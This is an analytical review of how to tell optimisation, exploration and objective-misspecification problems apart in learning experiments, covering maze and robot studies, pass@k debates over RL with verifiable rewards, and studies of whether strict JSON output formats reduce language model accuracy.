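Suppose two correct objectives both eventually lead to a true performance of 90. The learner halves its remaining gap to 90 every 50,000 steps with the fast objective and every 200,000 steps with the slow one.

| Training steps | Fast objective | Slow objective | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 45.0 | 14.3 | 30.7 |
| 100,000 | 67.5 | 26.4 | 41.1 |
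| 200,000 | 84.4 | 45.0 | 39.4 |
| 400,000 | 89.6 | 67.5 | 22.1 |
| 800,000 | 90.0 | 84.4 | 5.6 |
| 1,600,000 | 90.0 | 89.6 | 0.4 |

A study that stopped at 100,000 steps would report a loss of 41 points, and its readers might think the slow objective had reduced the learner's capability by more than half. Measuring at 50,000 steps as well would strengthen that impression, because the difference grows between the two points. With the slow objective, the learner needs four times as much training to reach any given score. That can be a serious drawback if each step takes a minute on a real robot, but the study should report it as added training time.

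A flat learning curve doesn't prove that training is complete either. In the example from Shang and colleagues, a learner with the true reward can stall for a very long time before it moves on to the best output. Many training programs also shrink their updates to almost nothing by a planned end point, so the curve goes flat whether or not the learner has finished. In that case the experimenters need to rerun the training with a longer schedule.

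### Signs of an optimisation problem

If a correct objective was merely harder to optimise, the difference between the arms should shrink when the experimenters train for longer, tune each arm separately or use a better optimiser. Lim and colleagues provide an example of a better optimiser. DAD, an earlier method, pursues the same goal as their agent but can follow exact gradients because it has a formula for the probability of each measurement. With the sources in two dimensions, DAD scored 7.97 on an estimate of the information gained, and their agent scored 7.10. Their agent still fell short of DAD when given a better reward based on the same formula, so their conclusion that the reinforcement learning algorithm was the main limitation seems right.

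Another sign is that a policy that scores well under the objective also does the task well. Such a policy could come from the other arm of the experiment or from a person guiding the robot by hand. Suppose a person guides the dishwasher robot to put nearly every plate in its own slot, which scores close to the maximum under the precise reward and gets about 95 plates clean. If the trained robot scores far lower on the same reward and gets only 55 clean, the reward favours the right behaviour but the robot has failed to learn it.

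One good policy that scores well doesn't prove the objective is correct, because a worse policy might score even higher, as stepping back and forth did under the charging robot's faulty bonus. Experimenters should therefore examine the highest-scoring policies they can find from any source and check that true performance keeps rising with score, up to the highest scores found. Even if it does, longer training gives a learner more chances to find the right behaviour, so a difference that shrinks with training could still be an exploration gap.

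## Testing whether the learner explored less

Even a correct objective can reduce what a learner tries. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) give the example of a household robot trying to reach a coffee machine. If it is rewarded only for arriving, it may wander for a very long time without earning anything. If it is rewarded for reducing its straight-line distance to the machine, it may drive into a nearby dead end and stay there.

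Penalties can have a similar effect. If the robot loses points for bumping into furniture, it may learn to stand still before it finds the machine. Early success can also narrow exploration, because a robot that happens to find a slow route may keep repeating it instead of finding a faster one. These losses are all part of the exploration gap if the robot would do well once someone supplied the right experience.

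### Mazes with misleading dead ends

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) studied dead ends using simulated robots in two mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, and the evolutionary algorithm NEAT bred new networks from the high-scoring ones. In one condition, robots scored more the closer they finished to the goal. In another, called novelty search, they scored more the farther they finished from where other robots had ended up. The novelty score ignored the goal, although a run stopped once a robot reached it. A third condition assigned scores at random.

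| Score | Medium maze, runs solved | Medium maze, average robots tested | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives the first figure for the hard maze as 4 of 40, which makes no real difference.) In the hard maze, the search had to pass through robots that finished much further away before it could find one that reached the goal, so breeding from the closest robots was no better than breeding at random.

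Lehman and Stanley conclude that pursuing the objective was itself the problem, since the same algorithm solved the maze almost every time with a different score. But the closeness score was correctly specified, because a robot at the goal gets the highest possible score and a perfect optimiser would therefore solve the maze. The score measured straight-line distance, which ignores walls, so the population filled up with robots stuck in dead ends.

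A score based on the remaining distance along the corridors would be just as precise and have the same best policy, but it would not lead robots into dead ends. If robots learned well from it, the problem would be how the experimenters measured progress, not that they used an objective. Lehman and Stanley could fairly reply that anyone who can measure the remaining route already knows the way through the maze. They argue that the intermediate steps to an ambitious goal may be unknown in advance.

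They also varied how precisely novelty search described where a robot finished. They laid grids over the hard maze, from four squares to about 17 million, and treated robots in the same square as identical. Only the two coarsest grids made much difference. With the worse of these, which had 16 squares, novelty search needed about three times as many tests as usual. But when they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the maze in just 11 of 40 runs. This description is far finer than a 16-square grid, but it treats robots in different parts of the maze as the same, so what it left out mattered more than how detailed it was.

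Novelty search doesn't always help. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the maze, robots could end up somewhere new by wandering off into empty space. Novelty search solved this maze in 5 of 100 runs and search using the closeness score solved it in 2 of 100, a difference that isn't significant. Novelty search did help in a harder task, where a simulated two-legged robot had to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. Robots bred for novelty walked 4.04 metres on average, and those bred for distance walked 2.88. More than 40% of the runs that rewarded distance ended with gaits of fewer than four steps.

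### Better exploration under the original reward

Novelty search replaces the original score, so it can't show how well a learner would do with that score and better exploration. Ecoffet and colleagues tested this with Go-Explore. They suspected that earlier agents forgot how to reach promising places, or failed to get back to them because they took random actions on the way. Go-Explore stores the situations it has visited, returns to one by restoring a saved simulator state, and only then tries random actions. A second phase uses the best action sequences as demonstrations to train a policy that can cope with randomness.

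Go-Explore raised the best score on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from 11,618 to 43,791. On Pitfall, where earlier algorithms scored no points under the same conditions, it scored 6,954, slightly more than the average human. The researchers also tested a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf and earned a reward only for succeeding. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, earned no rewards in a billion frames, while policies trained on the solutions Go-Explore found succeeded in 99% of trials.

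This is strong evidence that the sparse reward was good enough once the arm had some successes to learn from. PPO's optimiser can't explain its failure, because PPO never earned a reward to learn from. Go-Explore did have some unusual advantages, though. It could jump back to a saved state, which a real robot can't do, and for the arm the researchers chose which situations to treat as alike. But that grouping alone doesn't explain Go-Explore's success, because an agent that used the same grouping and earned a bonus for visiting new situations never found the reward, despite 50 times as much training.

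### When a reward discourages trying things

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, kept the task the same and changed the reward. In one of their grid worlds, an agent has to find an invisible path to a goal. Stepping off the path sends the agent back, so it has to remember which steps were safe. The researchers tried several rewards with and without E3B, a bonus for observations unlike those earlier in the episode. These are the success rates for RetNet, one of the five types of memory network they tested:

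| Reward | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the goal | 16% | 56% |
| Penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path | 0% | 55% |
| Small reward for re-entering known squares | 7% | 55% |
| 0.1 for each step of progress along the path | 75% | 61% |

With the penalty, the success rate dropped to zero for every type of network. The agents learned to stay on squares they knew to be safe until time ran out. Malegaonkar and colleagues argue that the penalty doesn't change the best policy, because the agent can avoid falling. Their claim may be a little too strong, since an agent searching for an invisible path will probably fall a few times. But an agent that falls ten times and then reaches the goal earns 1 − 10/128 ≈ 0.92 before discounting, while one that stays put earns nothing.

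The penalty harms learning early in training. Suppose a beginner falls 20 times per episode and reaches the goal in 5% of episodes. Its average return is 0.05 − 20/128 ≈ −0.11, so it can improve its score by staying put, and then it never learns the path. The same kind of penalty did not cause this failure in another grid world, where the agents had no equivalent safe place to wait.

Malegaonkar and colleagues propose two definitions to replace the usual idea that a sparse reward is an infrequent one. A reward is structurally sparse if a simple rule can compute the expected reward without tracking the history that the agent needs to remember. For example, the reward for reaching the goal is structurally sparse because the rule can ignore the path. A reward is potentially sparse if adding some potential-based shaping would improve the results of always taking the action with the best immediate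 reward. They apply the second definition only to rewards that meet the first.

The table shows that a reward's frequency is a poor guide to whether the agent will learn the path. The researchers made the reward for re-entering squares as frequent as the reward for progress, but the agent learned the path only with the reward for progress. Adding the bonus to that reward lowered the success rate from 75% to 61%, so more exploration isn't always better.

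Exploration wasn't always enough either. Adding the bonus to the plain goal reward improved two older types of memory network only from 14% to about 18%, probably because they couldn't remember the path after finding it. All of these experiments used small, simple worlds and one learning algorithm, so the exact numbers are unlikely to carry over to other settings.

### Children in mazes

Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Exploration*, had children aged four to six explore virtual mazes. Some had a goal and a trail of small rewards leading to it, while others had only the goal. The children then had to find the goal again, and finally to reach it with the best route blocked. The researchers expected children who had followed the trail to struggle in the final phase because they would have seen less of the maze.

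In the initial data, the dense rewards made children less likely to explore, but this didn't hurt their performance in the final phase. Data collection was still under way, so the result is tentative. In a separate experiment, children who had freely explored up to 71% of a maze later found a sweet in 66 steps on average, compared with 95 steps for children who had explored about 22%. This suggests that exploring helps, but the children who explored more may have been better at mazes anyway.

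### One attempt or many

Researchers have a similar dispute about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches language models to solve new problems or just makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. This method trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, typically with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

They often measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) gives the formula for a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt:

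pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. The averages over the two problems are:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 30% | 45% |
| Pass@2 | 51% | 49.5% |
| Pass@10 | 97% | 50% |

The trained model is clearly better with one attempt, slightly worse with two and much worse with ten. More training on the second problem won't help, since no attempt at it will ever earn a reward. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains the results of real experiments in much the same way, as training moving success towards certainty on some problems and making it less likely on others.

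The best-known of these experiments are in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on mathematics, code and visual reasoning before and after this kind of training. The trained models did better with a few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose to the tens or hundreds. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a training run done for the paper, the success rate with one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the rate with 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

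A base model could get some answers right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest maths problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 such problems in one set, it had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning. They conclude that current training makes models more efficient at finding solutions they could already produce, but doesn't give them new reasoning abilities.

### The reply and the newest results

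Liu and colleagues (2025) replied with a model called ProRL. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), they argue that prolonged training expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also reports gains from prolonged training of a small model, including 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. But these gains can't settle the dispute, because both sides agree that training helps when a model has few attempts.

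Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, re-examined the evidence that base models overtake trained ones. Across nine public models tested with ordinary limits on answer length, no crossover remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The limits distorted the results because base models tend to write longer answers. At 8,000 tokens (word fragments), the limit cut off 30.6% of one base model's answers and 12.2% of those from its trained version, DeepScaleR. On the same 1,000 problems, Yang found no crossover at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a statistically supported one at 32,000.

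Yang then ran a cleaner test on 1,060 competition problems with the longest limit. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, including ProRL, fell behind their base model somewhere between about 11 and 63 attempts. The results didn't support a loss for two models with 7 billion parameters. So the crossover occurs in some cases, but it's less general than Yue and colleagues thought.

Individual problems closely resembled the two-problem example. The base model solved two of them in 14 of 128 attempts each. After ProRL's training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. On average, the trained model did better on most hard problems, and the losses came from 2–3% of the problems the base model could solve, where the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. It usually still failed on these problems when given up to 4,096 tokens of correct reasoning to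 start from.

Yang also trained models with GRPO, a common algorithm for verifiable rewards, and measured them with up to 4,096 attempts. The GRPO models fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. A model trained by supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example solutions, stayed ahead of the base model throughout. This fits the argument in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) that training on verifiable rewards mostly reweights a model's existing solutions unless it gets exploration from outside. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions stayed ahead of its base.

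Studies with fewer attempts can easily miss the crossover. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that GRPO raised pass@1 from 19.2% to 42.6% and pass@32 from 62.7% to 69.4%. The trained model's lead shrank from 23 points at one attempt to 7 points at 32. These results don't show whether the lead would have disappeared by 200 attempts.

There is also evidence that training can add abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, although a growing number of other problems stopped being solvable. Luck may explain part of the gain, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. But the paper also reports that updating the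 model only on problems where all eight training attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, which is harder to attribute to luck.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* argues that Yue and ProRL's developers are both right under different conditions, and that a crossover is unavoidable only when the losses reach the hardest problems the base model can sometimes solve. This seems plausible, since training evidently both adds and removes solutions. However, most of these experiments used fairly small models, so they provide little evidence about the most capable systems.

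Training optimizes the reward harder without making it more detailed, so none of this shows that a more detailed objective reduces capability.

### Training for one attempt and scoring many

Part of the apparent loss may come from a mismatch between the training objective and the test. The usual reward scores each attempt separately, which trains the model for pass@1, so a pass@256 test measures a different objective.

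The mismatch matters when the model can't tell which method a problem needs. If it could learn to solve every problem on the first attempt, both scores would be 100%. But suppose one method solves 60% of problems and another solves the remaining 40%. Always using the first method gives the best pass@1, 60%, but pass@10 is also 60%. Choosing a method at random each time lowers pass@1 to 50% but raises pass@10 to 99.9%. Even a perfect optimiser of pass@1 would do badly on pass@10, so this is a misspecification gap if the designer wants success within ten attempts.

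*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes training on pass@k directly, by maximising the expected best reward among k attempts. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) gives the formula for a related method called Pass@k Training. If a model makes N attempts at a problem and N₋ of them are wrong, the reward for the group is the chance that k attempts drawn from it include a correct one:

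1 − C(N₋, k)/C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With eight attempts and k = 4, the first correct answer raises the group's reward from 0 to 0.5, while going from four correct answers to eight adds less than 0.02. Under the ordinary reward, each correct answer adds the same amount. Pass@k training therefore gives a model much more reason to find its first solution to a hard problem than to perfect an easy one.

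The correct objective depends on the use. A programmer with good automatic tests can generate a hundred programs and keep one that works, so pass@100 is a reasonable goal. Someone who asks a medical question and reads only one answer needs a high pass@1.

### Checking that exploration was the cause

If an objective reduced exploration, the learner should try fewer distinct behaviours under it. Experimenters can count the places a robot visits or the different methods a language model uses. They should do this early in training, because a learner that has already found the best behaviour will also repeat itself.

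A narrower range of behaviour doesn't prove that reduced exploration caused the loss of capability, as the children's results suggest. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports that every algorithm it tested for training with verifiable rewards left models with fewer distinct kinds of correct solution. Models that kept more of them tended to have a higher pass@64, though the comparison covers only five or six methods at each model size. But a small model trained with GRPO lost about 6% of its solution types and still scored 93.0% on pass@64, compared with 92.8% for the base model.

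A stronger test is to increase exploration without changing the objective, for instance by starting a robot from varied states. Yue and colleagues did something similar by raising the number of training attempts per problem from 8 to 32. Pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still eventually outperformed the trained one. Too few attempts may therefore explain a small part of the loss, although 32 is not many for hard problems. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has an 8% chance of at least one success in 8 attempts and a 28% chance in 32.

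Adding randomness after training is a weaker test. Yue and colleagues made a trained model's answers as varied as the base model's, and the trained model improved slightly but still did worse than the base model. Training may already have made some correct solutions extremely unlikely, so the test can't rule out poor exploration during training.

Exploration bonuses also need care because they change the reward during training. E3B's bonus isn't potential-based shaping, so it can change which policy is best. Experimenters can reduce this problem by removing the bonus towards the end of training.

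Both arms of the experiment should get the extra exploration. If poor exploration caused the difference between their scores, that difference should shrink or reverse, as it did for the dishwasher robots. Suppose instead that varied starting states raise the score under a vague objective from 70 to 80 and under a precise one from 55 to 65. Both learners gained 10 points, so poor exploration was holding them back equally, and the 15-point difference between them needs another explanation.

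## Worked case: do strict output formats make language models reason worse?

A strict prompt can't limit what a language model explored in training, but it can still change how the model works through a problem. Output formats are a good test case, because software that uses a model's answers often needs them in a form such as JSON, which puts each piece of information in a named field:

{"reasoning": "3 boxes of 4 pens make 12 pens", "answer": 12}

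In principle, a format like this shouldn't affect accuracy, since it concerns only how the model presents its answer. Any accuracy that the model does lose is the format tax:

format tax = accuracy in free text − accuracy in the required format

A format can be strict because it demands a lot, such as twenty fields instead of two, or because software enforces it firmly. Studies of whether strict formats hurt reasoning have often changed both at once, along with other things.

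### The original claim

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format restrictions reduce a model's ability to reason, and that stricter restrictions generally reduce it more. They used three reasoning tasks: solving school maths problems (GSM8K), joining the last letters of several names (Last Letter), and working out the final arrangement of objects after a series of swaps (Shuffled Objects).

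The models answered in free text or followed instructions to use JSON or one of two similar formats, XML and YAML. Some also used JSON mode, a setting that is supposed to guarantee valid JSON. These are some of the results, mostly averaged over nine wordings of the prompt:

| Task and model | Free text | JSON by instruction | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
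| GSM8K, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.2% | 47.8% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 74.7% | 48.9% | 65.4% |
| Last Letter, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| Last Letter, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4% | 77.0% | 0.7% |
| Last Letter, Llama 3 8B | 70.1% | 28.0% | 7.6% |

Most rows fit the claim, but Gemini did better on Last Letter with instructions to use JSON, and Llama did better on GSM8K in JSON mode than with instructions alone. Scores also varied widely with the wording of the prompt. GPT-3.5's score of 25.2% on Last Letter has a standard deviation of 29 points across wordings, almost as large as the average loss.

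GPT-3.5's performance on Last Letter collapsed in JSON mode because, as Tam and colleagues found, every response put the answer before the reasoning. A language model writes one token at a time, so reasoning that comes after the answer can't help produce it. In effect, the experiment compared a model that reasoned before answering with one that didn't.

Another large loss came partly from unreadable output. Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.5% on GSM8K in free text and 23.4% in JSON, but 60% of its JSON responses couldn't be parsed. If all of these counted as wrong, the model got about 59% of the rest right, so parsing errors could easily account for half the loss. Tam and colleagues argue that such errors aren't the main cause in general. This seems right for GPT-3.5 and Gemini, which made almost no parsing errors.

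The strictest method wasn't always the worst. Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini with a newer setting that guarantees output matching a particular schema, not just valid JSON. It beat ordinary JSON mode by 5 to 10 points on all three tasks, and beat free text on Last Letter.

Strict formats also helped with some classification tasks. When Gemini had to choose among 49 possible diseases, its accuracy was 41.6% in free text and 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format reduced errors by limiting the possible answers. If so, the added detail was correct, since it ruled out only answers that had to be wrong.

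### A prompt that left out the format

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied on behalf of .txt, a company that sells software for structured generation, also known as constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the required format. The company has an interest in the result, but Kurt's main criticisms are easy to check against the prompts and outputs that Tam and colleagues published.

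In the Last Letter experiment where Llama scored below 10%, the prompt included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't identify the tool, mention JSON or list the fields. As Kurt points out, a well-informed person couldn't have worked out what to do from this prompt. The specification was incomplete, so the low score shows very little about how well Llama reasons in JSON.

Kurt wrote a new prompt that described the two fields and included a worked example with four names, like the test questions. Llama then scored 77% with constrained decoding and 73% without it. Both scores come from the JSON prompt, so they don't compare JSON with free text. They show only that enforcing the format did no harm when the prompt already asked for it. The difference is also small, six of the 150 questions.

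Kurt also found that the scoring method could change the results dramatically. Tam and colleagues had used another language model to find the answer in each response. Kurt scored one saved set of Llama's free-text responses in three ways:

| Method of finding the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strict text pattern | 35% |
| Language model | 57% |
| More flexible text patterns | 61% |

The strict pattern rejected answers such as "e-S-S-E" because of the hyphens. Tam and colleagues reasonably avoided such a pattern because they wanted to measure reasoning, not punctuation. But avoiding it favours free text if the designer needs answers that ordinary software can read. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5's free-text answers scored 43.7% with a strict pattern, lower than its 49.3% in JSON. Which score counts as true performance depends on how the designer will use the answers.

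### A loss that better prompts didn't remove

Kurt's experiments covered only Llama 3 8B, and the unstructured condition for two of the three tasks still asked for JSON. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, fixed this by writing a real free-text prompt that was otherwise as similar as possible. The results for Llama hardly changed:

| Task | Free text | JSON with constrained decoding |
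|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.0% | 79.5% |
| Last Letter | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| Shuffled Objects | 42.7% | 43.9% |

In the original study, Llama scored 26 points lower on GSM8K, 42 lower on Last Letter and 11 lower on Shuffled Objects when it followed instructions to use JSON. All of these losses disappeared with the better prompts and constrained decoding.

GPT-4o-mini was different. Castillo found almost no difference on GSM8K or Last Letter, but a clear loss on Shuffled Objects:

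| Method | No worked examples | Three worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 95.1% | 92.7% |
| Function calling | 79.7% | 69.5% |
| JSON mode | 81.7% | 62.6% |
| Guaranteed JSON schema | 89.8% | 65.9% |

Without examples, the model scored about 5 points lower with the guaranteed schema than in free text. Tam and colleagues had found a gap of only 1 point on the same task, because the model scored 82.9% with their free-text prompt. Castillo's prompts raised both scores, but they raised the free-text score more. Better prompts can therefore reveal a penalty for strict formats as well as remove one.

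Stricter methods didn't always lose more points. Without examples, the guaranteed schema lost 5 points, the best result of the three JSON methods. With three examples, it lost 27, so something about the examples probably lowered the score more than the enforcement did. The comparison also wasn't perfectly even, because Castillo allowed three retries after a parsing error and used a slightly more lenient parser for free text. But errors were rare on this task outside function calling, so neither is likely to explain much of the gap.

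### Separating the prompt from the enforcement

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models on JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Their main innovation was to separate the performance lost by asking for a format from the performance lost by enforcing it. They compared free-text answers with answers to a prompt that asked for the format, then ran the same prompt with constrained decoding.

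Let p(x) be the probability that the model would choose x as its next token. Constrained decoding gives blocked tokens a probability of zero and scales up the rest:

p_constrained(x) ∝ p(x) if x keeps the format valid, and 0 otherwise

Constrained decoding can distort the answer because it checks only the next token. Suppose the format requires a whole number. Without the constraint, the model starts with a 7 nine times in ten, but then nearly always continues with ".5" and stops only 1% of the time. It starts with an 8 one time in ten, and then stops 90% of the time. It would therefore write the whole number 8 about ten times as often as the whole number 7 (9% compared with 0.9%). Constrained decoding could still produce a 7 nine times in ten, because it blocks the decimal point only after the model has written the 7.

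Many researchers have tried to correct this distortion. Lee and colleagues found that it was a fairly small part of the problem for six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), which they tested on competition maths problems, graduate science questions and logic puzzles. On average, a prompt that described the format and gave examples lowered scores by 3.9 points. Constrained decoding lowered them by another 1.6 points and raised the share of correctly formatted responses from 56% to 92%.

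Losses were widespread across the 144 combinations of six models, three tasks, four formats and two decoding methods. In 76 combinations, the result differed significantly from free text, and 72 of those differences were losses. If formats had no effect, we would expect about seven significant results by chance, split roughly evenly between gains and losses. Maths was the worst affected, with significant losses in 40 of its 48 combinations, while most of the results on science questions weren't significant.

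Scoring errors initially inflated even these losses. On the maths problems, software that looked for exact answers marked some correct responses wrong because of their formatting, such as "10%" when the expected answer was "10". When Lee and colleagues had a language model judge whether answers were equivalent, the average loss fell by about a third, from 10.1 to 6.6 points.

The format tax in these experiments was also not just a result of bad prompts. Lee and colleagues added descriptions of the format, worked examples, and both together, but most of the loss remained. The formats were also simple, with one part for the reasoning and one for the answer.

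### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

If models reason worse because they have to reason and format at the same time, separating the two should help. Lee and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In the two-pass method, the model answered in free text and then converted its answer to the required format in a second response. In the other method, the model reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before writing its formatted answer.

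The two-pass method significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations and made 2 worse, with an average gain of 6.8 points. The scratchpad improved 43 and made 11 worse, with an average gain of 9.2 points. When both conditions included a scratchpad, formatted answers were usually about as accurate as free-text answers.

The two-pass result is strong evidence that the models hadn't lost the ability to solve the problems. But it slightly overstates how much accuracy the separation restored, because a second pass gives a model another chance to correct its answer or state it clearly, whatever the format. Two-pass answers often beat free-text answers, and Olmo 3.1 32B scored about 8 points above its free-text baseline on the science questions. A fairer control would give the free-text condition a second pass too.

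Lee and colleagues think a format request causes errors by shortening or redirecting the visible reasoning. In their data, 71% of formatted responses were shorter than the free-text ones, and answers most often changed from right to wrong on questions where the length changed most. This is some evidence for their explanation, but harder questions may produce both longer answers and less stable ones. The scratchpad results are more convincing, because the model saw the same format request and used similar amounts of hidden reasoning on each question with or without it.

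Separation also helped with writing, though less completely. Writing in LaTeX lowered the judged quality of essays and other texts by 5 to 16 points, even when the judge saw the text without the markup. Models recovered much of this loss when they wrote in free text first, but not when they used the scratchpad.

Three of the four closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, gained 1 to 3 points on average when the prompt asked for a format. The fourth, an older model called GPT-5-nano, lost 5. Lee and colleagues reasonably conclude that structured output doesn't inherently make models perform worse.

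A format can also improve reasoning. One open-weight model tended to start logic puzzles by filling in a table before it had worked through the clues. When a JSON format gave it a field for step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy rose by about 8 points.

### Long schemas and short token limits

*Capacity, Not Format*, a single-author preprint (Fan, 2026), seems to contradict the result for Claude Haiku 4.5. Fan found that the same model lost 36 points on hard maths problems when it had to answer in JSON. The results probably differ because Fan's schema was much larger. Among other things, it required the model to restate the problem, classify it, estimate its difficulty, list the known values, describe possible pitfalls, verify every step and suggest another method.

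Such a long prompt could do harm even without JSON. Fan therefore added a matched prose control, which asked for the same analysis under ordinary headings. The results on 100 problems, averaged over three runs, were:

| Condition | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | 89.3% | 88.7% | 62.3% |
| Detailed prose | 89.0% | 80.7% | 53.7% |
| JSON with the same content | 88.7% | 52.5% | 34.3% |

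The prose control lowered Haiku's score by 8 points and GPT-4o-mini's by about 9, so part of the loss came from the extra work the prompt required. JSON lowered their scores by another 28 and 19 points, respectively.

For Haiku, most of the extra loss came from a limit of 2,048 tokens per response. The limit cut off 49% of its JSON responses, and 45 of the 49 truncated responses were wrong. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, only 2% were cut off and accuracy rose from 52.5% to 84.0%, slightly above the prose control's 80.7% under the shorter limit. The prose score might also have risen with a higher limit, but these results give little reason to think that JSON itself made Haiku reason worse.

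GPT-4o-mini gives stronger evidence of a real format effect. The limit never cut off its JSON responses, and raising it changed the score only from 34% to 36%. The matched prose prompt asked for almost the same information, so incomplete instructions, truncation and the amount of analysis are unlikely to explain the remaining 19-point loss.

Fan then varied the size of the schema. These results come from a separate set of runs, so the baselines differ a little:

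| Required output | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | 86.0% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| JSON, answer only | 89.7% | 17.0% | 53.7% |
| JSON, one reasoning field | 90.3% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
| JSON, separate steps | 86.0% | 54.3% | 47.1% |
| JSON, full schema | 55.3% | 42.3% | 36.3% |

Requiring a JSON response with one reasoning field barely lowered these models' performance, so brackets, quotation marks and named fields weren't enough to cause the loss. This result also explains why Lee and colleagues found no loss for Haiku, since their formats had a single part for reasoning and they allowed 8,192 tokens.

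The shortest schema lowered GPT-4o's score the most, to 17%. It allowed only the answer, leaving no room for working. If the designer wants correct answers, this is a misspecification, because it rules out the responses most likely to contain them. The other models' scores barely fell, perhaps because the prompt requested only JSON but nothing enforced this, so the models could still work through the problem first.

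Fan attributes the larger losses to reasoning and formatting competing for a model's limited capacity. Models with capacity to spare can do both. This is plausible but hard to test, because capacity is hard to measure separately. Sonnet's and Haiku's accuracy was almost the same with free reasoning, yet only Haiku's collapsed. Fan notes that on problems both models solved, Sonnet typically used 94 tokens and Haiku 665. This explains why Haiku ran out of space, but it doesn't show that formatting took anything away from its reasoning.

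Fan also asked models to solve the problem first and then convert the solution to JSON. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%. However, this prompt also used a much shorter schema, similar to the one with separate steps. Haiku scored 86.0% with that schema while reasoning and formatting together, so the shorter schema could explain all of its gain. GPT-4o-mini scored 47.1% with it, about 10 points below its score with delayed formatting, so the order probably did matter for that model.

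### Stronger models and results that didn't repeat

The strongest model in Fan's experiments, Claude Opus 4.7, fell from 96.2% with free reasoning to 91.0% with JSON on 133 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. It solved ten problems only with free reasoning and three only with JSON. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time if the format had no effect.

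The model also lost 4 points on graduate science questions, which wasn't significant either. Combining the two tests gives a p-value of 0.024, but Fan decided to combine them after seeing the results. Adding a third test, which showed almost no loss, raises the p-value to 0.17. These results are weak evidence that strict formats slightly reduce a strong model's accuracy. With the model's extended thinking switched on, the AIME gap shrank to 2.3 points, which is again too small to distinguish from chance.

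The finding that Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected is also less certain than it looks. When Fan later repeated the test with the full schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while its scores in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the provider was running the model. That may be right, but only the responses with the longest schema got worse, which suggests that long schemas make performance easier to disrupt, even for a model that can usually handle them.

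Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) present the clearest null results in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-4o on eight sets of problems with JSON, XML and YAML. Their prompts used the same two components, reasoning and answer, in every format, and they repeated each comparison with several versions of the instructions. They report that the format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios.

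The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of format and task, each judged at two significance thresholds. At the usual 5% threshold, only two combinations showed an effect. JSON lowered accuracy on shuffled objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, while YAML raised it on a letter puzzle from 94.0% to 97.7%. We would expect about one such result by chance. YAML also lowered the score on a coding task by 4 points, but this was significant only at the looser 10% threshold.

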